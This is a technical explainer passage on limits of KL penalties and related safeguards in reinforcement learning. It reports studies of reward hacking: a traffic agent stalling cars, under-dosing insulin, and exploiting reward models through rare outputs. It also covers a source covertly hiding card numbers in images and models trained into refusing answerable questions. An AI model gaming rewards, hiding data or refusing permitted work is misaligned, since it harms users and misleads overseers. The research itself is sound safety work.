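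The imitator chose among about 531,000 models of the travel agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only about 12,300 steps per run required a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of them, which would be manageable in many jobs.

The simulation did far better than the proof guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can never exceed 32,768 anyway. The models under consideration were also certain to include the simulated travel agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this assumption is often unrealistic, since no computer model of a person will be exactly right.

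This imitator may assign zero probability to every available action, so an optimiser held close to it must be able to decline to act. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser should ask a person whenever it declines. Designers could also give unfinished episodes zero reward, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

### Why no practical version was available

The remedy has a proof but has not been tested experimentally, because no computer can keep track of every program that might describe a person, and Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation. The obvious substitute is an ensemble of a few separately trained models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite earlier work in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed, but the tasks in that work could be restarted after a mistake. Models trained on the same data could easily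 miss the same possibilities, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that is practical to run. It takes k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which. Each round draws an output from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with probability

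(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k)

An output will usually fail this test if only one model assigns it a high probability. After R failed rounds, the method gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance across the s safest models. When s is 1, the rule uses the lowest probability that any model assigns to the output, as the pessimistic imitator does.

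One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

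The main obstacle is that two good language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the method nearly always refuses. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better when there are few possible outputs, which might suit an agent choosing among the buttons on a page. But the guarantee covers one output at a time, and small risks can accumulate over an episode. Kalai and colleagues also didn't train an optimiser against the combined models, so their experiment doesn't test the remedy that Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors proposed.

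Other work keeps the idea of asking for help but changes when the agent asks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor and must avoid mistakes it can't undo. It proves that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks otherwise. This is much simpler than comparing every possible program, but it requires a good measure of closeness, because two checkout pages can look almost identical when only one charges the customer's card.

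*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same rule for keeping plausible models to theories of how the world works, to bound the probability that an action causes harm, whoever proposed it. The bound holds only if the true theory had enough prior weight, so choosing α is difficult here too.

### Good results by unfamiliar means

Even with a perfect version of the remedy, a reference built from human behaviour would discourage useful steps that no person would take, along with harmful ones. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that people can often recognise a good result without being able to produce it. We might happily reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if no person would have taken some of its steps. Another commenter replied that if we know enough about a new situation to judge what deserves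 a reward, we can probably also judge what normal behaviour would look like there.

Cohen and colleagues largely accept this loss of performance. They expect their approach to produce agents that avoid catastrophe and are somewhat better than people, but they don't claim the agents would perform as well as possible.

A commenter in the same discussion also suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, for example by examining a short summary of each episode. After the first few lines, Mixtral assigned a high probability to almost every token the silent teacher produced, but a summary stating that the teacher never spoke would look odd at once. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether a language model gives such summaries a low probability.

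## Can small changes in actions lead to large harm?

A KL penalty compares the trained policy with the reference on the pages the agent reaches, but it doesn't directly measure which pages those are. An agent can differ from the reference at a single click, match it exactly afterwards, and still spend the rest of the episode on pages the reference rarely reaches.

### One unusual click

Suppose a shopping site has an ordinary checkout and a separate section for business orders. The reference policy clicks through to the business section in 5% of episodes. After training, the agent goes there every time, perhaps because bulk discounts raise its score. Always making that click gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. The agent then follows the reference policy for the rest of the episode, so the divergence doesn't grow. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward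 by 0.3, however long the episode lasts.

Suppose the developers tested the reference on 1,000 episodes and saw no harmful orders. By the 3/n rule from the section on penalty strength, they can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful orders is below 0.3%. But only about 50 of those episodes entered the business section, so the limit there is 6%. The trained agent always enters that section, so its rate could be as high as 6%, which is 20 times the overall limit. The reference may well also be worse in that section than elsewhere, since it had few demonstrations to learn from there.

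Many small changes can have the same effect as one large change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained an agent to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin, so the agent learned to give less than the reference policy did. Its typical doses were only slightly smaller, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

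### Proxies that fail off the usual path

Laidlaw and colleagues describe where a policy ends up by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each combination of situation s and action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1(situation s and action a at step t)]

The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of each pair's reward weighted by its share.

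They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as a policy optimised for such a proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy.

In one traffic simulator, average speed looks like a good proxy for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. An agent trained on speed alone stopped its car permanently on the slip road. This kept motorway traffic moving quickly, but the cars stuck behind the agent never reached their destinations.

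### The four-state counterexample

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their theorem covers KL and the other f-divergences, averaged over the steps of an episode and scaled by any increasing function that starts at zero. For each such penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy has a higher penalised score but a lower true reward than the reference.

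The environment has four states. The table gives the numbers for r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's share of time | Bad policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| s2 | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| s3 | +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| s4 | −1 | +1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

An agent that starts in s1, s2 or s4 stays there. In s3, it can stay or move to s4. The proxy is right about s1 and s2 and wrong about s3 and s4. The overall correlation is positive because the reference policy spends more time in s1 and s2.

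On each step in s3, the reference policy moves to s4 with probability 1 − γ, here 1%, while the bad policy does so with probability 2%. That small change lowers the average true reward from 0 to −0.083 and raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.083. The KL divergence is about 0.004 nats on each step in s3, and only 0.00033 nats averaged over all steps.

A larger β would stop this particular policy, but a longer task defeats the larger β.

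| γ | Chance of leaving s3 (reference, bad policy) | Fall in true reward | Average KL per step (nats) | Summed KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10%, 20% | 0.080 | 0.0038 | 0.038 |
| 0.99 | 1%, 2% | 0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.032 |

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the agent's policy and the reference policy become almost identical at any given step, but the agent has more steps in which to leave. The harm therefore does not fall towards zero along with the average divergence.

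The theorem only rules out a guarantee. It doesn't show how often action penalties fail on ordinary tasks, because its environment is built to defeat a penalty chosen in advance.

### Why the sum behaves differently from the average

This is consistent with the earlier result that KL summed over an episode limits how much more likely any event can become. The penalty in the theorem includes the factor 1 − γ, which makes it an average per step rather than a sum.

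The discounted sum of the KL at each step does limit how much the agent's situations can change. Stopping an episode at a random step and recording only the current situation and action discards the rest of the history, which can't increase the divergence. The KL between the two occupancy measures is therefore at most the sum. In the four-state example with γ at 0.99, the occupancy KL is about 0.014 nats and the sum is about 0.033 nats. For text generation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. On a website, several routes can lead to the same page, so the sum may also count harmless differences in route.

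A per-step average, by contrast, can obscure a single unusual decision. In a 2,000-step task, the click into the business section adds only 0.0015 nats to the average, so a cap on the average allows more such clicks as tasks get longer.

Penalizing the summed KL doesn't make a given β strong enough, though. In the four-state example, the agent earns reward at every step, so the reward adds up too. At γ = 0.99, the bad policy gains 8.3 in total proxy reward with a KL of 0.033 nats, so it beats the reference at any β below about 250. A fixed cap on the summed KL would limit the damage. A reward that arrives once per episode, as in most web tasks, would also limit it, because that reward doesn't grow with the number of steps.

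### Penalising where the agent ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty on the occupancy measure itself, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ‖μ_ref) = E[μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a)] − 1

The average is over the pairs that the trained policy visits. Training then maximises the average proxy reward minus λ · √χ². Their theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward relative to the reference:

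true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference. To derive the limit, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to a different occupancy measure can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

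In the four-state example, √χ² is 0.166 for the bad policy, and the theorem's penalty is 0.144. The penalty is larger than the proxy gain of 0.083, so the bad policy now scores below the reference.

Chi-squared also rises much faster than KL as a policy moves into situations the reference rarely visits. Suppose an agent spends all its time in situations where the reference spends 5% of its time. The KL is then at least 3.0 nats and √χ² is at least 4.4. If the reference spends only a millionth of its time there, the KL is at least 13.8 nats, but √χ² is at least 1,000.

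The guarantee holds only if the agent never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The right λ also depends on r, which developers can't calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where better policies exist but the lower limit never rises above zero, so optimising it would leave the agent at the reference policy.

### Results in simulators

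The team tested the penalties in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in a small grid game about watering tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. "Occupancy" refers to situation-action pairs.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
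|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the most relevant to small changes. The team tried 14 strengths of the KL penalty on actions, and none gave a median above the reference's. Penalising occupancy, with either divergence, closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. In the tomato game, most of the improvement appeared only when they penalised occupancy using chi-squared divergence.

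These results use the best strength for each penalty, which the team chose by looking at the true reward. A developer without access to that reward could easily choose a bad strength. In the traffic simulator, making the best chi-squared penalty four times weaker lowered the median from −1.15 to −54.35.

They also trained a chatbot from human preferences. They treated each response as a single action, so penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising actions, and only the choice of divergence matters. At the best penalty strengths, the chatbots trained with the chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of comparisons with the reference. Those trained with the KL penalty won 12% to 54%, because one of the five had learned to exploit the reward model.

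None of these tests involved a web agent. The nearest work is *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), in which Shi, Yuan and colleagues built an occupancy constraint into a method that learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories. They report better results than existing methods on three sets of multi-turn agent tasks.

### The trouble with estimating occupancy

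KL on actions is easy to compute because both policies output the probability of every token. They don't output how often they reach a given page, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's situation-action pairs from the reference's. If the discriminator is well trained, its output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures.

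The chi-squared penalty takes the exponential of that output, so an error of 5 in the logarithm becomes a factor of about 150. To keep training stable, the team capped the penalty on each pair and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training. But the cap weakens the penalty on the rarest situations, where it should be strongest.

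Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original discriminator had too little training. The agent still spent time on pairs that the reference never visited, and training the discriminator for longer considerably reduced that time. They prove that the estimate's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, their discriminator flagged no unvisited pairs, but they suspect it may have missed rare ones. Web pages would probably be even harder, since prices, dates and adverts make almost every page new in some way.

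Liu and colleagues also propose a different objective, which maximises the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation r. For rescaled rewards, it is

r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the bad policy in the four-state example, this equals −0.083, exactly the change in true reward. The objective still depends on χ², so it needs the same discriminator.

Even a perfect estimate doesn't help if good behaviour is far from the reference. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a frozen reference and a policy that exploited the proxy. They tested KL and chi-squared penalties on occupancy, with two ways of adding randomness to the policies, in ten runs of each of four grid games. In one game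 no weight worked in any run, and in a tomato-watering game a suitable weight existed in at most 30% of runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues got good results on their own tomato game, but their reference policy had been trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added, so it was already close to good behaviour.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

An agent can also gain a lot of proxy reward from a situation it rarely visits, if the reward there is large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies earn almost no more of it than the reference policy does.

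A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If an agent raises its chance of scoring above some very high t to c/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average reward rises by at least about c, since those high-scoring episodes contribute at least t × c/t = c. The table gives the KL for c = 10 with two kinds of tail.

| Score t | Share of episodes above t | KL if the reference's chance is 1/t³ (heavy) | KL if it is e⁻ᵗ (light) |
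|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can achieve the same gain by exploiting ever larger and rarer errors, and the divergence shrinks towards zero, whereas with the light tail that gain always takes about 10 nats.

Summing the KL over the episode doesn't help here, because the proof already uses the divergence between whole trajectories. Applying KL to occupancy doesn't help either. Chi-squared divergence does better. For the heavy tail in the table, √χ² grows from 100 to 10,000 as t rises from 100 to a million, so larger exploits incur larger penalties. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences, which include a logarithmic version of chi-squared. Limiting these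 divergences keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, such penalties kept the proxy closer to the true score than KL did.

Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep increasing both the reward and the divergence, which could still produce real gains, than to find the bad policies. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL at a fixed value, like the controller of Ziegler and colleagues. Once the proxy reward is very large, making a rare exploit more extreme raises the reward more than improving ordinary answers does. They support this concern with an informal model, not a proof. Their proof that the bad policies exist assumes that the agent's own choices fully determine what happens next, which is true of writing text but not of using a live website.

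### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed too.

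Since sampling rarely finds extreme cases, the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A policy with the same divergence could instead write only the best one in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses.

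This result is reassuring about two reward models from before mid-2024, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also doesn't show that light-tailed errors are enough to keep the true reward from falling. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can rise without limit as β shrinks if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. But the true scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there were not independent of quality.

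An example from the paper shows how much it matters that the reward model's errors be independent of answer quality. Suppose the model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes random errors on middling ones, and those errors are light-tailed and average zero. If the errors are large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to middling answers, and selecting for an extreme score brings no improvement.

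### What a pass-or-fail reward prevents

A pass-or-fail reward never exceeds 1, so no single episode can earn an enormous score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that when the reward's tails under the reference are at least as light as a normal distribution's, reward can rise by at most a multiple of √KL. For a reward between 0 and 1, the limit is √(KL/2). An agent within 0.01 nats of the reference over a whole episode can therefore raise its pass rate by at most 7 percentage points, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur.

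The bound has to apply to each episode's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that if designers bound the average reward instead, a policy can still reach the bound through a few enormous scores, and the KL penalty then favours doing so with as little change from the reference policy as possible.

Bounding the reward doesn't correct a grader's mistakes, either. The agent that always enters the business section still diverges from the reference policy by only 3.0 nats, and it passes if the grader accepts what it does there. Bounding can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if it received the same reward for a moderate one. A pass-or-fail grader for a shopping agent has the same flaw if it gives 0 both for ordering the wrong size and for emptying the customer's account.

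## Why does the penalty sometimes fail to stop a policy from collapsing?

A policy can collapse even when the reward is sound and the reference behaves well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models that may decline to answer a question. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −λ and abstaining 0. Developers use such rules to discourage confident guessing, but models trained on this one with a KL penalty learned to refuse almost everything, including questions they could answer. Refusing everything scores worse under this rule than answering only the easy questions, whereas the silent teacher earned more reward by staying silent.

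### What the scoring rule rewards

If the model is right with probability q, answering earns (1 + λ)q − λ on average. This is positive only when q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

Suppose that 80% of the questions are hard, with q = 0.25, and the rest are easy, with q = 0.95. Answering a hard question earns −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.725. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.145 across all questions. A model that answers 88% of both kinds averages −2.07, and one that refuses every question gets 0.

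With the 88% model as the reference, a policy that refuses everything has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.12 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty subtracts only 0.02 from the reward, so total refusal still scores much higher than the starting policy.

### Why the pull fades

Let the model answer with probability σ(v), where σ is the same function that turned reward differences into probabilities in RLHF. The number v is the answer logit, and v₀ is its value under the reference, here 1.99. For this two-way choice, the derivative of the policy-to-reference KL with respect to the answer probability is v − v₀. The answer probability itself changes with v at the rate σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). Multiplying the two gives the penalty's pull on v:

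β · σ′(v) · (v − v₀)

As v falls, the distance between v and v₀ grows steadily, but σ′(v) shrinks almost exponentially. The reward gradient also contains σ′(v), multiplied by the average score for answering. In the example, that average would be −2.355 if one logit controlled every question. The next table gives the sizes of the reward and penalty gradients at β = 0.01.

| v | Answer rate | Reward's push towards refusing | Penalty's pull towards answering |
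|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.59 | 0.0050 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.11 | 0.0023 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.0058 | 0.0002 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |

As v goes from 0 to −6, the policy moves further from the reference, but the penalty's pull back toward it becomes 25 times weaker. An entropy bonus doesn't help, because the term that weakens the penalty's gradient also appears in the bonus's gradient.

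The shared factor cancels when the two forces balance, so it slows training without changing where training would end. If every question had its own logit, v would settle at v₀ plus the question's average score divided by β. That is about 74 for the easy questions and −311 for the hard ones, as the designers want. Che and colleagues prove that policies of this kind don't collapse.

### When the theorem applies

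Collapse can therefore happen only if training on some questions changes the policy's behavior on others. The theorem assumes that the logit is c₀ + c₁ · φ, where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence. Training on the hard questions lowers c₀, which also lowers the logit for the easy ones. A large enough c₁ could separate the two groups, but c₁ grows only logarithmically with training time.

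The theorem also requires that answering everything loses score on average, and that abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. Developers can check its other, more technical conditions from training logs. One is that the penalty cancels no more than half of the reward's progress. In the main simulation, it never cancelled more than 0.8%.

Under these conditions, the average reward rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. In the one-logit example, this happens because the answer rate p, once small, falls at a rate of about 2.355 · p², so p is about 1/(2.355t) and the average reward is about −1/t. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement, but tracking the answer rate on questions that the reference gets right would reveal the problem.

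The collapse eventually ends, once c₁ becomes large enough for the model to answer the easy questions again. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how large c₁ must be.

### The experiments at two scales

Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times on short factual questions, 80% of them hard for the model and 20% easy. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering exactly.

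On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median answer probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training hadn't erased its knowledge of the answers.

In a control run, the team removed the reward updates from the hard questions and kept everything else, including the penalty. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that those updates caused the decline on the easy questions. At the end of the main runs, the reward's gradient on a test batch was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

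In a single training run, a 7-billion-parameter model that initially answered about half of the easy questions also collapsed within ten steps. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The model escaped the collapse between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered.

Both models came from one family, and the team chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lower the score. Two earlier projects that used λ = 1 reduced false answers without runaway refusal. At λ = 1, answering raises the expected score if a model is right more than half the time, so answering every training question in those projects may not have lowered the score.

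Group normalisation adds a separate problem. If only one of the G attempts in a group is an answer and the rest are refusals, GRPO rescales that attempt's reward to √(G − 1) if the answer is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. In a group of eight, these values are about 2.65 and −2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if λ were 1 and favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time.

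Discarding groups in which every attempt refuses and resampling doesn't prevent the collapse either. The expected change per attempt stays the same, but the model makes fewer updates for the same number of attempts. The penalty acts once per update, so it has less effect.

### Always answer, and abstain later

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

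α · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. At deployment, a separate rule shows the answer only if c exceeds the threshold, such as 82%.

The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1. Training would then reward the model for getting worse at hard questions. With α = 2, the two scores are 1.39 and 1.

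With α at 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of easy questions it would answer at deployment rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model ended with 94% accuracy and would answer 98% of the easy questions. In these runs, the confidence came from a small trained layer that read the model's internal state. The team didn't test confidence that the model states in words.

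### Could an agent learn to stop early?

Che and colleagues studied question answering, so applying their findings to agents that stop early or do nothing is an inference. A plain pass-or-fail reward wouldn't cause this collapse, because a failed attempt scores no worse than stopping. The collapse becomes a risk if a failed attempt loses points, stopping earns zero and most training tasks are too hard. A designer might create these conditions by penalising wrong purchases or deducting points for each step.

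An agent can stop on any page, whereas the models in the experiments made one decision at the start. Even for question answering, nobody has tested the theory on refusals in free text. If the inference holds, a similar fix would be to have the agent finish every task in a simulated shop and report its confidence, then use a separate rule to decide whether to place a real order.

### Estimating the KL from samples

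The calculation above used the exact KL, but most training code estimates it from samples. Schulman described three estimators, k1, k2 and k3. GRPO normally uses k3, which ZeroGUI replaced with k2. The next table applies all three to the example at v = −6, where the true KL is 2.10 nats. The last column gives the average gradient with respect to v when the estimator is a term in the loss. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative number moves the model back towards answering.

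| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is an answer | If it is a refusal | Average | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(π/π_ref) | −5.87 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 0 |
| k2 | ½ · [ln(π/π_ref)]² | 17.3 | 2.24 | 2.28 | −0.020 |
| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π) | 349 | 1.24 | 2.10 | −0.878 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true KL divergence, but k1 can be negative for a single sample, even though a KL divergence never is. k2 is slightly biased, but its gradient is correct.

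A KL estimator can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which samples it produces. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that software that differentiates the estimate treats the samples as fixed and misses this effect.

For k3, the gradient of one sample is

∇ ln π − (π_ref/π) · ∇ ln π

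We average over samples from the current policy by multiplying by π and summing over all possible outputs. The first term becomes Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. In the second term, π cancels, leaving −Σ π_ref · ∇ ln π. This is the gradient of the reference-to-policy KL, which explains the mismatch in GRPO that Zhang and Ba pointed out.

With k3 in the loss, the average pull on the answer logit v is β · (σ(v₀) − σ(v)), which rises from 0.0038 at v = 0 to 0.0088 at v = −6. At v = −6, this pull is larger than the reward's push of 0.0058, so on average the model would move back towards answering.

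However, almost all of that pull comes from sampled answers. At v = −6 the model answers once in about 400 attempts, so only about 2% of groups of eight contain an answer, and the pull is close to zero in the rest. At the answer rates that the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached, about one group in 6,000 would contain an answer, and k3 would multiply that answer's effect by more than 40,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the noise from such updates accumulates and makes training unstable.

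Even without sampling noise, this penalty would limit the collapse but not prevent it. In the one-logit example with β = 0.01, the reward and the penalty balance when the model answers about 0.4% of the time. A deployed model that always takes the more likely option would still refuse everything.

In the language-model experiments, Che and colleagues added k1 to the reward instead of using k3. This gives the correct gradient of the policy-to-reference KL, so an estimator error can't explain the collapse. Their method also compares each attempt's log-ratio with the average of the others in its group. When every attempt is the same one-token refusal, the differences are zero and the sampled penalty has no effect.

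### What estimator errors do in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using the KL estimator k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| k3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Reference-to-policy gradient, stable training |

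The answer-or-refuse example shows the danger of using k3 in the reward. A sampled answer has a k3 value of 349, so subtracting k3 from the reward heavily penalizes the answer that the reference would give. At v = −6, this pushes the model further towards refusing on average.

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, it scored about 6% higher than k3 in the loss on mathematics questions and 19% higher on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%. But smaller values of β gave better results, and in a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code, training without a penalty did best. The study therefore shows how to implement a penalty correctly, but not that every task needs one.

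Tang and Munos found little difference between k3 and the correct gradient when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its starting point. They then trained a model of that size to match a 70-billion-parameter model, so the two policies started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 made little progress. A collapsed policy is also far from its reference, so tests on healthy runs may miss the problem.

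Reusing older samples introduces another error. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 estimates neither KL when the tokens came from a different policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the token. Because the ratio also changes with the policy, differentiating the product restores the missing part of the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of k3 but updates the policy with the gradient of k2.

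These corrections restore the policy-to-reference KL, whose pull fades. An answer-or-refuse decision has only two options, so a developer could compute either KL exactly from the two probabilities. The reference-to-policy KL would then pull on the policy at every question, even when no answer is sampled. Zhang and Ba's top-k estimator could do the same for a larger vocabulary if the answer token were among those it computes exactly. Neither approach has a published test on abstention.

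### Training on the reference's own answers

Another way to avoid waiting for a rare answer is to draw the samples from the reference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, do this before training begins. They sample several answers to each question from the starting model and store the questions it nearly always gets right, with one correct answer for each. During training, the loss on these questions is the reference-to-policy KL, which is lower when the model keeps the stored answer likely. The other questions have an ordinary reward and no KL penalty.

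If the model almost never answers, a stored answer still pushes v up at nearly full strength. This should help against the abstention collapse, since the stored answers would come from the easy questions that the model stops answering. But Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and database queries, where the problem was a loss of variety and old skills. Models trained with a policy-to-reference penalty, or with no penalty, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The new method had higher success than GRPO on both single and repeated attempts, and it largely prevented forgetting on other kinds of task.

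Li and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to the direction of the KL. Their method also rehearses correct answers and removes the penalty from hard questions, so direction may not explain all of the gain. Shah and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that variety depends more on the strength of the penalty and on how rewards compare with the reference's probabilities.

A second version of the method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both policies with their average. With the same β, its pull in the abstention example also weakens, from 0.001 at v = 0 to 0.00007 at v = −6. The reference-to-policy KL keeps its pull, but it does much less to stop a policy from making a rare exploit common. Protecting against both problems may require both penalties, or a separate check for rare actions.
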